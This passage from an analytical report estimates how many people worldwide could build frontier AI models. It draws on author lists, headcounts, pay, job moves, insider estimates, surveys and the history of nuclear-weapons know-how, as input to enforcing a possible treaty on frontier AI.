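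Neither test includes DeepSeek. Its V3 model used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Yet it performed comparably to leading closed models of its day. Performance is a better guide than computing power for counting skilled people, because a team that gets good results with little computing power could presumably make use of more. Fortune (2026) names Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu as developers that released high-performing open models in early 2026. Zhipu is already among the twelve, so adding the other three and DeepSeek gives 16.

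That number depends partly on judgements about borderline cases. Inflection and Aramco have not kept pace with the leaders, and Xiaomi could reasonably be included. Dropping the first two and adding Xiaomi would bring the count back to 15.

### Multiplying the two numbers

| People per laboratory | 5 laboratories | 12 laboratories | 16 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 (DeepSeek's Key Team) | 155 | 372 | 496 |
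| 48 (median of five named cores) | 240 | 576 | 768 |
| 81 (on at least four of DeepSeek's first five papers) | 405 | 972 | 1,296 |
| 356 (all authors of DeepSeek's seven papers) | 1,780 | 4,272 | 5,696 |
| 465 (DeepSeek's researchers and engineers, September 2026) | 2,325 | 5,580 | 7,440 |

The top three rows are estimates of core contributors, and the bottom two are estimates of all contributors. The choice between these two counts affects the estimate more than the uncertainty about the number of laboratories does. Counting 16 laboratories instead of 12 raises any row by a third, while counting all of DeepSeek's authors instead of only its Key Team multiplies the estimate by more than eleven.

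Multiplication can count the same person twice, because some researchers appear on the lists of more than one laboratory. After leaving DeepSeek, Fuli Luo became the corresponding author of Xiaomi's MiMo report, so a count that combined DeepSeek's original Key Team with Xiaomi's core would include her twice. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* says at least five key researchers had left DeepSeek since the second half of 2025, for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. Two of the four employers are among the laboratories discussed here.

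The problem is worst for cumulative lists like the 356. *DeepSeek-V4* names 318 people, including business staff, so at least 38 of the 356 are missing from it. If every laboratory's cumulative list were out of date by the same proportion, and all the missing people had moved to another of the 16 laboratories, the total would fall from 5,696 to about 5,100. But some of them will have left the field or gone to companies that train no frontier models. They still have the skill, so a register of capable people should include them.

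DeepSeek marks the names of people who have left, which gives a rough measure of turnover. TechNode (2026) reports that ten of V4's research and engineering contributors had left by the time the paper appeared. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* marks seven of the remaining 260 as departed and no longer lists about eight more, although some may have changed how they write their names. That is a loss of 3 to 6 per cent in about five months, or roughly 6 to 14 per cent a year. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* marks eight of Poolside's 80 or so researchers and engineers as having left, though over an unknown period.

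At a 10 per cent annual departure rate, 16 laboratories with 5,700 contributors would lose 570 people a year. Arrivals currently matter even more. About 220 of the 465 researchers and engineers on DeepSeek's September list had not been on the V4 list. By the autumn, a count of the company that was accurate in April would have missed almost as many people as it included.

DeepSeek was unusually lean when Zegart and Johnston first studied it, so its early figures are a poor guide to the largest laboratories. OpenAI credited more people on GPT-5 alone than DeepSeek credited on its first seven papers. If the five developers with the largest training runs have 1,000 contributors each and the other 11 have 250 each, the total is 7,750. The 1,000 figure is a guess, but the total is close to the 7,440 people there would be if all 16 laboratories had a technical staff the size of DeepSeek's in September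 2026. A reasonable range is therefore 5,000 to 8,000 contributors, of whom about 500 to 1,300 are core contributors.

On the same assumptions, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration would be about 0.09 for contributors, compared with about 0.01 for China's AI researchers as a whole. Contributors should therefore be much easier to locate than published researchers.

Leaders are harder to count this way. Bhagia and colleagues list five people under technical leadership, and the K2 Team lists two under concept, design and leadership. If each of 16 laboratories had two to five leaders, there would be 32 to 80 in total. However, those two projects had far smaller budgets than the largest laboratories, and counting only the people in top positions leaves out deputies who could lead but have not had the chance.

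## What hiring, pay and job moves reveal

Author lists reveal least about the American companies that train the most capable models. But outsiders can find out roughly how many people these companies employ, what they pay and whom they recruit from one another. A company that offers one engineer twenty times the usual pay presumably doesn't expect to find many others who could do the job as well.

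### How many people the laboratories employ

OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 by the end of that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, published by the technology news site The Information. The site's organisation chart for November 2025 (Palazzolo and Muppidi, *OpenAI*) gives more than 3,000. By March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 within the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Fortune (2026). The July 2026 version of the chart (Palazzolo, *OpenAI*) still gives 4,500. Steady hiring towards that target would have brought the total to about 6,000 by July, so either OpenAI fell behind its plan or the July figure was out of date.

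Anthropic has grown even faster. It had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 at the end. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites the company's filing for its initial public offering, which lists roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. At least 82 per cent of the staff in September had therefore worked there for less than 21 months.

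Outsiders disagreed widely about Anthropic's size until that filing settled the matter. Palazzolo, in *Anthropic*, put it at around 3,000 employees in May 2026, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives 4,747 for June. Revelio, a workforce-data company, was probably closer. If the lower figure were right, Anthropic would have added more than 500 people a month over the summer, against an average of about 200 since the end of 2024. But Revelio also gives 617 employees for 2023, twice as many as Pasricha. Anyone relying on public estimates could have missed a third of the staff, even though Anthropic is one of the most closely watched companies in the world.

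These totals include lawyers, sales staff and product engineers, and neither company says how many of its employees train models. But OpenAI's credits for GPT-5 name 483 people, at most 16 per cent of the staff it had a few months later. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary's accounts show research and development costs of £117.8 million, or 45 per cent of its £264.1 million administrative expenses. The share of its staff who train models is probably lower, since companies usually count product engineering as research and development. Anthropic's vacancies also point to a large commercial side. In June 2026 the job-listing site TrueUp showed 378 openings there, 60 of them in marketing and finance.

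If 16 to 45 per cent of staff are technical contributors, OpenAI would have about 700 to 2,000 and Anthropic 850 to 2,400. The estimate of 7,750 contributors worldwide was based on 1,000 at each of the five developers with the largest training runs, which is near the bottom of both ranges. With 2,000 at each, the worldwide total would be 12,750, so the upper limit should be about 13,000 rather than 8,000.

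Companies with less to sell have a different mix of staff. Nearly four in five of the people DeepSeek credited on its September 2026 model had technical roles. Google and Meta report staff numbers only for the whole company, including their advertising businesses, so those totals don't help count AI developers.

### What high pay can show

An employer will not knowingly pay more than a person's work is worth to it, and it does not need to pay much more than the best rival offer. Pay therefore becomes very high only when the work is extremely valuable and employers can't find enough substitutes for the people who do it.

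By that test, a small group of AI researchers looks very scarce. Reuters reported in May 2025, in an article carried by Gulf Times, that top researchers at OpenAI regularly received more than $10 million a year and that Google DeepMind had offered packages of $20 million a year. Top engineers at large technology companies averaged $281,000 in salary and $261,000 in shares. The researchers were being paid or offered roughly 20 to 40 times as much as engineers already near the top of a well-paid profession.

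*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a review of 2025 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each in 2014 and that top pay had reached $500,000 by 2017.

But a huge gap in pay can come from a small gap in ability. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on compute. A researcher who makes its training 1 per cent more efficient saves it $100 million, and one who makes it 0.8 per cent more efficient saves $80 million. The laboratory could sensibly pay the first researcher $20 million a year more, although both can do the job. Employers also value a track record, because someone who has already trained a frontier model is a safer choice than an equally able person who has not, particularly when a mistake could waste months of work on thousands of chips.

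High pay is therefore good evidence that employers regard few people as the best, but weaker evidence that few people are good enough. The number of people who are good enough matters more to a government trying to prevent a prohibited project, because such a project could hire the researcher who saves 0.8 per cent.

Pay also doesn't capture everything that attracts researchers. Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that OpenAI's offer in 2023 was not the best one financially. He accepted it because the company would commit people and compute to the work he wanted to do. A company with few chips might have to offer much more money to attract the same person, and might still fail.

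### Meta's recruitment in 2025

In July 2025 Meta began recruiting for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with packages worth up to $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, listed the people he wanted and visited some of them at home. He hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI, and Ruoming Pang, who had overseen AI models at Apple. Pang's package was worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years.

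The most famous offer is weak evidence of what anyone earned. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package from Meta that the Wall Street Journal valued at up to $1.5 billion. That figure assumed the highest possible bonuses and exceptional growth in Meta's share price, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's later reporting. Tulloch joined Meta a few months after refusing the offer, on undisclosed terms.

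Scarce ability is only one explanation for offers of this size. Wei and Chung had worked on reasoning models, so Meta was also buying recent knowledge of a rival's methods. An employer can learn a method by hiring only a few people, and the knowledge loses value as it spreads. Some of the money also replaced shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving their old employers, and that part doesn't measure their skill.

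Meta also paid for more than research ability. It spent $14.3 billion on a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and gave Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, a leading position. In *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, Mealha attributes Wang's value to his understanding of how companies build and scale AI systems, including the data, infrastructure and organisation.

Meta's wealth only partly explains this spending. A poorer company would have bid less for the same people, but Apple is also extremely rich, and it declined to match Meta's offer to Pang, which was higher than the pay of any Apple executive except the chief executive. The two companies apparently valued Pang very differently.

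By September 2026 Meta had released competitive models, according to 凤凰网. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed leaving until the new model family, Muse, was out. Meta was already among the five developers with the largest training runs before the recruitment drive, so a chip shortage does not easily explain why it had fallen behind. The new staff may well have made the difference, but Meta is only one company, and it also reorganised its AI work and kept buying chips.

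### Pay in late 2026

High pay now extends well beyond a few stars. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 a month for each of them, according to Kabir's *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026). That is almost $1.3 million a year, averaged across everyone from researchers to office staff, and more than twice the 2025 average for top engineers at large technology companies. The true average is slightly higher, because Kabir appears to have divided by the number of employees at the end of the quarter, when the company was largest. OpenAI's British staff cost even more in 2025, about £2.3 million each according to Ingham, with two thirds of that in shares.

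Anthropic's pay averages $1.3 million a year per employee mainly because the company pays largely in shares, which investors now value very highly. In the first half of 2026, share awards accounted for $1.9 billion of the $2.6 billion rise in its personnel costs over a year earlier. The average covers all staff, including accountants, and is unlikely to reflect the value of each person's skills.

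The value of shares that employees already hold is even weaker evidence of scarcity, because someone who joined early and did routine work could hold more than a brilliant researcher who joined in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates that employees' options and share awards were worth an average of $43.9 million per worker at the $83 share price Anthropic set in November. The options let employees buy shares for an average of $2.91, so more than 96 per cent of their value came from the difference between that price and $83.

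These holdings also make employees expensive to hire away. About $85 billion of the total is in share awards that employees will receive only if they stay longer, an average of about $16 million per employee. A rival hiring a typical employee might have to match that sum before offering any rise. Future offers could therefore be very large even if the necessary skill became common.

The wage bill puts a rough limit on how many people can earn what Reuters reported for the stars. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $6.8 billion a year on staff. If most of its 5,300 employees earned $542,000, like top engineers elsewhere, the remaining money would cover about 400 people at $10 million or about 200 at $20 million. The limit would be somewhat higher if the others earned less. Companies also generally record share awards at their value when granted, so later gains don't appear in the bill.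 Even so, Anthropic probably has at most hundreds of people with star pay. That is more people than smaller developers name in their core teams, but far fewer than Anthropic's likely number of technical contributors.

Anthropic's personnel spending is also large relative to its spending on computers. In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.15 billion on personnel, about 35% of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* argues that high salaries are rational because they are a small percentage of what companies spend on data centres. That may be true of the stars' pay at Meta, but it is no longer true of Anthropic's total spending on staff.

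### Who moves, and where they go

If only a few people could do this work, laboratories would have to recruit mainly from one another, and the same names would keep reappearing. Some names do reappear. Tulloch spent 11 years at Meta, left for OpenAI in 2023, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, returned to Meta and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving again. Two of his co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, had moved to OpenAI, and in August 2026 Zoph left for Google and Metz for Meta.

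Whole groups move in the same way. During 2025 Microsoft took more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, and xAI hired over a dozen from Meta. Employers spend heavily to prevent this. Reuters found that OpenAI had offered a few top researchers $2 million in cash and at least $20 million in additional shares to keep them from joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Some had to stay only a year to receive the whole bonus. Google shortened the wait for some share awards from four years to three.

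This record exaggerates how much the laboratories hire from one another, because journalists report when a star leaves OpenAI for Meta but not when an unknown engineer leaves a bank for OpenAI. Headcounts correct for some of that bias, since a move between two laboratories leaves their combined staff unchanged. Between the end of 2023 and the autumn of 2026, OpenAI added at least 3,700 people and Anthropic about 5,000. That growth can only have come from outside the two companies, and Anthropic's recruits have included theoretical physicists. If even 16 per cent of the 8,700 were technical contributors, the two companies gained about 1,400 of them, net of departures. Some may have come from Google or Meta, but those companies were hiring too.

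Both patterns can hold because a small group of well-known people moves between the laboratories while the number of ordinary contributors grows. DeepSeek's author lists fit this explanation, since new names far outnumber departures.

### Start-ups founded by laboratory alumni

Since 2024, senior researchers have also left to found companies. FutureSearch, a forecasting service that uses AI to compile its evidence, has counted the senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whom it can confirm at six of these companies. Its totals are approximate minimums, because new companies publish little about their staff.

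| Start-up | Prominent alumni | Main former employer | Senior alumni confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy | OpenAI | 2 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, John Schulman | OpenAI | 5 to 9 |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Google | 4 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, Junhyuk Oh, Wojciech Czarnecki | Google DeepMind | 4 to 5 |
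| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou | Google DeepMind | at least 2 |
| AMI Labs | Sanghyun Woo | Google DeepMind | 1 to 2 |

The six companies together have about 18 to 24 confirmed senior alumni. Adding these to the 32 to 80 leaders at existing laboratories would give roughly 50 to 100 people. Not all of the alumni would qualify, because some have led research teams but never a whole training effort. But several plainly would, and a count of people now working at the large laboratories would omit them.

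Departures also show that laboratories can replace their leaders. Sutskever and Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, both left in 2024, and OpenAI went on to train GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra without them. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, and both companies now train frontier models. When leaders move to another company, deputies evidently step up to fill their posts, so the total number of leaders can grow. Since OpenAI alone could lose so many senior people and stay at the frontier, the number of people able to lead must be well above the number leading at any one time.

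The start-ups have changed the concentration of ordinary contributors much less. If six of them each took 50 contributors from the five largest laboratories, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index would fall only from about 0.095 to 0.085, on the earlier assumptions. But the number of organisations with someone who might lead a frontier effort would rise from 16 to 22, giving a government six more places to watch.

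The start-ups also train new people, even when their founders come from the small group of known experts. Murati recruited 20 OpenAI employees before she announced her company in February 2025, and within about three months the team grew to around 60, including more researchers from OpenAI and other laboratories. Reflection AI has grown to about 320 employees, few of whom are confirmed senior alumni of the three laboratories. The rest may include experienced people in more junior roles, but many are probably learning from a few veterans.

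Investors will pay a great deal for the founders alone. They valued Safe Superintelligence at about $32 billion in 2025, though it had not released a commercial product. Such founders may also be hard to lure back with money. By Mealha's account, Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he still held a $7 billion stake in OpenAI.

Even so, Tulloch, Zoph and Metz all left Thinking Machines for larger companies within about a year of its launch. Their reasons are not public, but the larger companies could offer far more compute as well as money, and compute had drawn Brown to OpenAI. As long as frontier training needs enormous clusters, the few companies that own them will tend to draw people back. If training no longer needed such clusters, founders could more easily stay independent, and the number of employers would probably grow.

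## Estimates by people inside the field

Several people who lead or recruit AI researchers have estimated how many people could build a frontier model, but most of them, including David Luan and Sam Altman, were answering different questions. In August 2025 Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research laboratory, put the number below 150. That same month Altman said it was probably tens or hundreds of thousands.

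### What each person was asked

Luan led research and engineering at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, then ran Google's language-model effort. He later co-founded a start-up, Adept, and moved to Amazon with most of its technical team. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Heath asked him how many people could "build and conceptualize training a frontier model, holistically". Luan said there were probably fewer than 150 people he would trust with "a giant dollar amount of compute" to do this. He said another 500 or so would be extremely valuable to an effort that already had a critical mass of those 150. He agreed with Heath that the total was probably still under 1,000.

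In December 2024, Heath asked Naveen Rao, then head of AI at the data company Databricks, whether fewer than 1,000 researchers were capable of building a new frontier model, and Rao said "Yeah" (The Verge, *The AI talent wars are just getting started*, 2024). Rao meant top researchers, and compared finding them to looking for the basketball player LeBron James. He treated the engineers who build and manage the infrastructure as a separate group, which he thought was growing. The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future* quotes him, without a date, as saying there are perhaps "only a couple hundred people in the world" with the necessary expertise, so 1,000 was an upper limit for him rather than an estimate. Heath suggested the figure of 1,000 to both Rao and Luan, which is part of the reason their answers agree.

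In May 2025, Reuters put the elite at between a few dozen and about a thousand people, citing eight sources. According to the version in Gulf Times, the estimate refers to "ICs", or individual contributors, whose technical work can determine whether a model succeeds or fails. The article gives no common definition, and the sources' estimates differ by a factor of about 30. A year later Mealha wrote in Euronews that perhaps only a few hundred people could build frontier systems at scale, without saying where the figure came from.

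Altman told CNBC that companies competing for AI talent were betting that a "medium-sized handful of people" would find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at intellectual work (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). But he thought OpenAI could probably find many thousands of people capable of such work, and that there were probably tens or hundreds of thousands in the world. He was counting people who could do the work if someone found and hired them, most of whom had presumably never trained a large model.

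### How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reached its figures

Only the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has shown how it arrived at its numbers. Article IX of its draft treaty would have governments keep in touch with researchers who work near prohibited topics, so in their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues estimate how many such researchers there are.

Scher and colleagues start with the contributor lists for six models: 470 people for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. These add up to 2,708. They raise the total to about 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI publish no comparable lists and other companies may also have capable staff. They add that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Their evidence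 for this is Luan's interview, so this isn't an independent estimate.

They also count much larger groups. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Ten chip and hardware companies employ 896,000 people, which matters to MIRI because its treaty would also restrict the design of better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, citing the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course.

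The broadest counts are a poor guide to who could train a frontier model. Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones, account for more than half of the hardware employees. Scher and colleagues suggest that there may be only a few thousand crucial hardware researchers. Having taken an introductory course is even weaker evidence that someone could contribute within a year or two.

The figure of 5,000 is more useful but already out of date. It includes about 2,300 people for Anthropic, xAI and every other company without a list, but Anthropic alone probably had 850 to 2,400 technical contributors by September 2026, judging by its headcount. The Gemini list also provides a count where the evidence from author lists had only a guess of 1,000 contributors at each of the largest developers. Google credited slightly more than 1,000 people on a 2024 model, although some may not have been technical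 staff.

In MIRI's later, broader summary, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) writes that the population relevant to frontier development is plausibly "on the order of thousands or tens of thousands" and calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

### Matching the estimates to the four tiers

If we sorted these estimates by size, each group would agree with itself automatically. The table below goes by what each speaker described.

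| Estimate by | Source | Date | Figure | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Luan | Heath | August 2025 | under 150 | Leaders |
| David Luan | Heath | August 2025 | about 500 more, under 1,000 in all | Core contributors |
| Naveen Rao | The Verge | December 2024 | under 1,000 | Core contributors |
| Eight Reuters sources | Gulf Times | May 2025 | a few dozen to about 1,000 | Core contributors, loosely defined |
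| Euronews | Mealha | May 2026 | perhaps a few hundred | Core contributors |
| MIRI | Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | about 5,000 | Contributors |
| MIRI | Scher | June 2026 | thousands or tens of thousands | Contributors and potential entrants |
| Sam Altman | Ma | August 2025 | tens or hundreds of thousands | Potential entrants |

The tiers explain roughly a hundredfold of the thousandfold difference between Luan's and Altman's estimates, leaving at most about tenfold unexplained. Apart from the low end of the Reuters range, which nobody defined, the estimates of core contributors run from a few hundred to 1,000, a factor of three or so. MIRI's estimate of 5,000 contributors is at the bottom of the 5,000 to 13,000 range that author lists and headcounts support. The widest gap is among potential entrants, where the top of Altman's range differs from MIRI's tens of thousands by a factor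 of about ten.

Luan's figures also fit what is known about individual laboratories. His 650 people would be about 41 for each of 16 laboratories, close to 48, the median size of the core teams that five developers name. His 150 leaders would be about nine per laboratory. That is more than the two to five whom some reports credit with technical leadership, but those reports omit deputies who could take over.

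### What they still disagree about

Luan's total of under 1,000 is hard to reconcile with the thousands of people whom laboratories credit and pay. His further 500 would be "extremely valuable contributors". If he meant to count everyone who can do useful work, his total is five to 13 times too low. His argument for a low number is that every decision in model training affects every other, because pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all change the same set of parameters. In ordinary software, by contrast, one person can build the save feature while someone else builds cloud storage. He says that adding people to model training therefore causes more interference than in almost any other kind of work, and that a project does better with ten of the best people than with 100 who are merely competent.

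If Luan is right, many of the people on the longest credit lists add little, or even get in the way. DeepSeek and Anthropic evidently disagree, since both have kept growing quickly. But some of their new staff serve customers or maintain older models, so this growth doesn't prove that a single training effort needs them all. Luan's argument is most convincing for the small group that makes the decisions about a model, and weaker for data, evaluation and infrastructure, where large teams seem to divide the work successfully.

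Luan's estimate of 150 also counts only people he would trust with this work, which is a stricter test than ability. People can earn that trust only by doing the work, and very few have had the chance because there have been very few training runs of that size. The estimate may therefore partly reflect how many opportunities the industry has offered. An investor could insist on a proven leader, but a prohibited project might have to settle for someone unproven, and some of those people would succeed.

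The disagreement about potential entrants is partly about how long people would take to learn. Altman set no limit on this for his hundreds of thousands, so he would count a gifted physicist who needed four years, though that physicist would not be a potential entrant. Luan thinks junior people can reach the frontier surprisingly quickly, so he could accept Altman's number without changing his own. They would then differ mainly over how many people laboratories can train at once.

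### The speakers' interests

Nearly everyone who has given an estimate had something to gain from it. Amazon had brought in Luan's team from Adept, and in the same interview he had to explain that deal and called the market price of such people "totally rational" because there are so few of them. Rao was recruiting for Databricks, which was raising close to $10 billion, mostly so that employees could sell their shares, and the scarcity of such people helped explain why it needed the money. Both men have since left to start something new, according to GeekWire and Bloomberg's *Databricks AI Chief to Exit, Launch a New Computer Startup* (2025). Founders can raise more money if investors believe that hardly anyone else could do the job.

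Altman had the opposite incentive. Meta was offering his employees enormous packages, and a large talent pool would make that strategy look wasteful and give OpenAI's own stars less reason to expect a matching offer. He said that some companies had decided to chase "a few shiny names". In late 2023, before the bidding war, he had emphasised how rare the best people were rather than how many capable ones there were, writing admiringly of "10,000x engineer/researchers". The two statements don't strictly conflict, since a few people could be far more productive than the rest of a large pool of capable ones.

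MIRI wants a treaty that would be easier to enforce if few people could break it, which gives it a reason to favour low numbers. But it also publishes high numbers, along with the lists and headcounts behind them, so anyone can check the arithmetic. It also rounded 2,708 up to 5,000, which goes against its interest. Its estimate of contributors is therefore more credible than a recruiter's unsupported number, though it relies on the same kind of author lists as the range it appears to confirm.

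### The Metis List

If the elite is as small as Luan thinks, people who know the field should be able to name its members. TBPN, a technology talk show, tried this in the summer of 2025. TBPN Digest's *TBPN launches the Metis List, ranking the world's top 100 AI researchers* (2025) describes the first version of the list, which drew on Google Scholar data and advice from major laboratories. It says Silicon Valley recruiters, including Mark Zuckerberg, were already using the list.

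A second version came out about two weeks later with 128 names, according to TBPN Digest's *TBPN Metis List expands to 128 AI researchers* (2025). OpenAI employed 24 of them, Google DeepMind 23, Anthropic 22 and Thinking Machines Lab 12, which together make up 63 per cent of the list. These four organisations' shares alone give a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of 0.106, so the people listed are at least slightly more concentrated by employer than contributors as a whole, whose index is about 0.09. Of the 128 researchers, 51 came from the United States, 13 from Britain and 12 from Canada.

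The editors chose the length of the list, so it is not evidence of the size of the elite. The changes between versions are more informative. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was missing from the first version and ranked third in the second. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went from the top ten to unranked. Noam Brown of OpenAI rose 36 places to 13th. These changes were too large to reflect differences in skill over a fortnight. The editors had decided that they were relying too heavily on citations and social-media attention, and switched to insiders' judgements of each person's impact.

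Even the revised list has obvious gaps. It includes two researchers from DeepSeek and none from ByteDance, because the editors could find out little about secretive Chinese laboratories. Critics also noted that it omits Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and the programmer John Carmack. The list includes the philosopher Leibniz, who died in 1716, as a joke.

Some teams asked TBPN to take their members off the list so that rivals would not try to hire them. A government would have better information than a talk show, including tax and employment records, but it would also struggle to judge from outside who matters most. The people on such a list and their employers have good reasons to make that judgment harder.

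### Are people or chips the scarcer input?

Another way to judge scarcity is to ask researchers what holds their work back. The best-known survey of this kind came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which reported in 2023 that AI researchers generally worried more about talent than about compute. According to *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), the team surveyed researchers in the United States in the spring and summer of 2022, finding them through conference and journal papers and LinkedIn profiles. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses.

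Ninety per cent of respondents said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project. Only 52 per cent said the same about large amounts of compute, and 51 per cent about unique data. If their project's budget doubled, 52 per cent would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute.

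These answers are now mainly of historical interest. The survey predates ChatGPT's release, and two thirds of those who completed it were academics. Musser, the CSET report's lead author, wrote in The Hill that policy should respond to the whole AI field and not only to "a few important but anomalous language models", which are the frontier models that matter here. The heaviest users of compute, who were the respondents most like today's frontier developers, were more likely to worry about getting enough of it and to make it their first spending priority.

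The respondents also expected compute to matter less in future. Fifty-nine per cent strongly agreed that it had driven progress over the previous decade, but only 40 per cent strongly agreed that it would over the next. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31 to 53 per cent. So far, frontier laboratories have needed ever more compute as well as better algorithms.

No newer survey on this scale seems to cover the same questions with frontier staff. The closest is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews from August and September 2025. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 were interviewed, and 11 of those worked or had worked at frontier companies. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews, while one participant called human time a key constraint. Another said that $100,000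 of compute used for AI research might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. But the interviews were about AI systems that do AI research, and human labour is bound to look less scarce if software can do the researchers' work, so the results don't show that laboratories would choose more compute over more researchers today.

Economists estimate how easily one input can replace another. A standard model sets research output at (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where K is compute and L is labour, both measured relative to their present levels. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), is higher when compute and labour can replace each other more easily. Suppose a laboratory loses nine tenths of its compute. With an elasticity of 2, it could maintain its output by employing about 2.8 times as many people. With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of people could not raise its output above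 a fifth of the original level.

The real elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is unknown. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it by fitting two models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the elasticity is above 1, so compute and labour are substitutes. In a second model, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, it is below 1, so they are complements. If the second model is right, a group with plenty of skilled people but few chips would make little progress, and controlling chips would therefore limit what those people could do. If the basic model is right, a large enough group could make up for much of the missing hardware, and controls on chips alone would not be enough to limit its progress.

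## How quickly newcomers acquire the skill, and what AI tools change

A pool of 5,000 to 13,000 contributors will stay small only if the skill is hard to acquire. The nuclear bomb is the classic example of a dangerous technology that depends on such skill. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers had equations, computer programs and records of earlier tests, but they still relied on judgement, such as knowing when to trust a program's prediction. They had learned this from older colleagues and from seeing designs tested. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if testing stopped and designers retired without training successors, the ability could fade. A country that later wanted a bomb would then have to reinvent part of the craft, even if it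 had kept the documents.

The history of the early nuclear powers gives this argument some support. The United States took about three years to build a bomb, the Soviet Union four and Britain five, although Soviet spies had obtained design information and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Smaller budgets and the difficulty of making plutonium explain part of the delay. However, between 1964 and 1967 the Livermore weapons laboratory had a few young physicists with no weapons experience try to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design.

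AI developers can practise far more often than bomb designers could. A small training experiment takes hours on one chip, and a beginner can download working code and run dozens of such experiments. Training at the largest scale is more like bomb design, because few people have ever taken part in a run on 100,000 chips and nobody can repeat one casually. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, newcomers without experienced colleagues should progress slowly even with plenty of chips. If the main barrier is secrecy or money, they should catch up soon after someone publishes the method or the price falls.

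### Who replicated GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release its parameters, so anyone who wanted an equivalent had to train one. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Google, whose language-model work was then separate from DeepMind's, took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. The difference probably reflects priorities more than ability, since DeepMind had already seen what larger models might achieve, while Google had paid them less attention.

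Meta set out to copy GPT-3 and published the result, OPT-175B, in May 2022, two years after the original. The project itself took only about 78 days, against roughly 92 for GPT-3, and Meta's core team had about 11 people to OpenAI's 25. The final training run cost Meta perhaps $1.7 million, a seventh of OpenAI's estimated $12 million, mainly because chips had improved. Meta also used free software, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, to divide the model among many chips. Previously, specialists had to work out their own way to do this.

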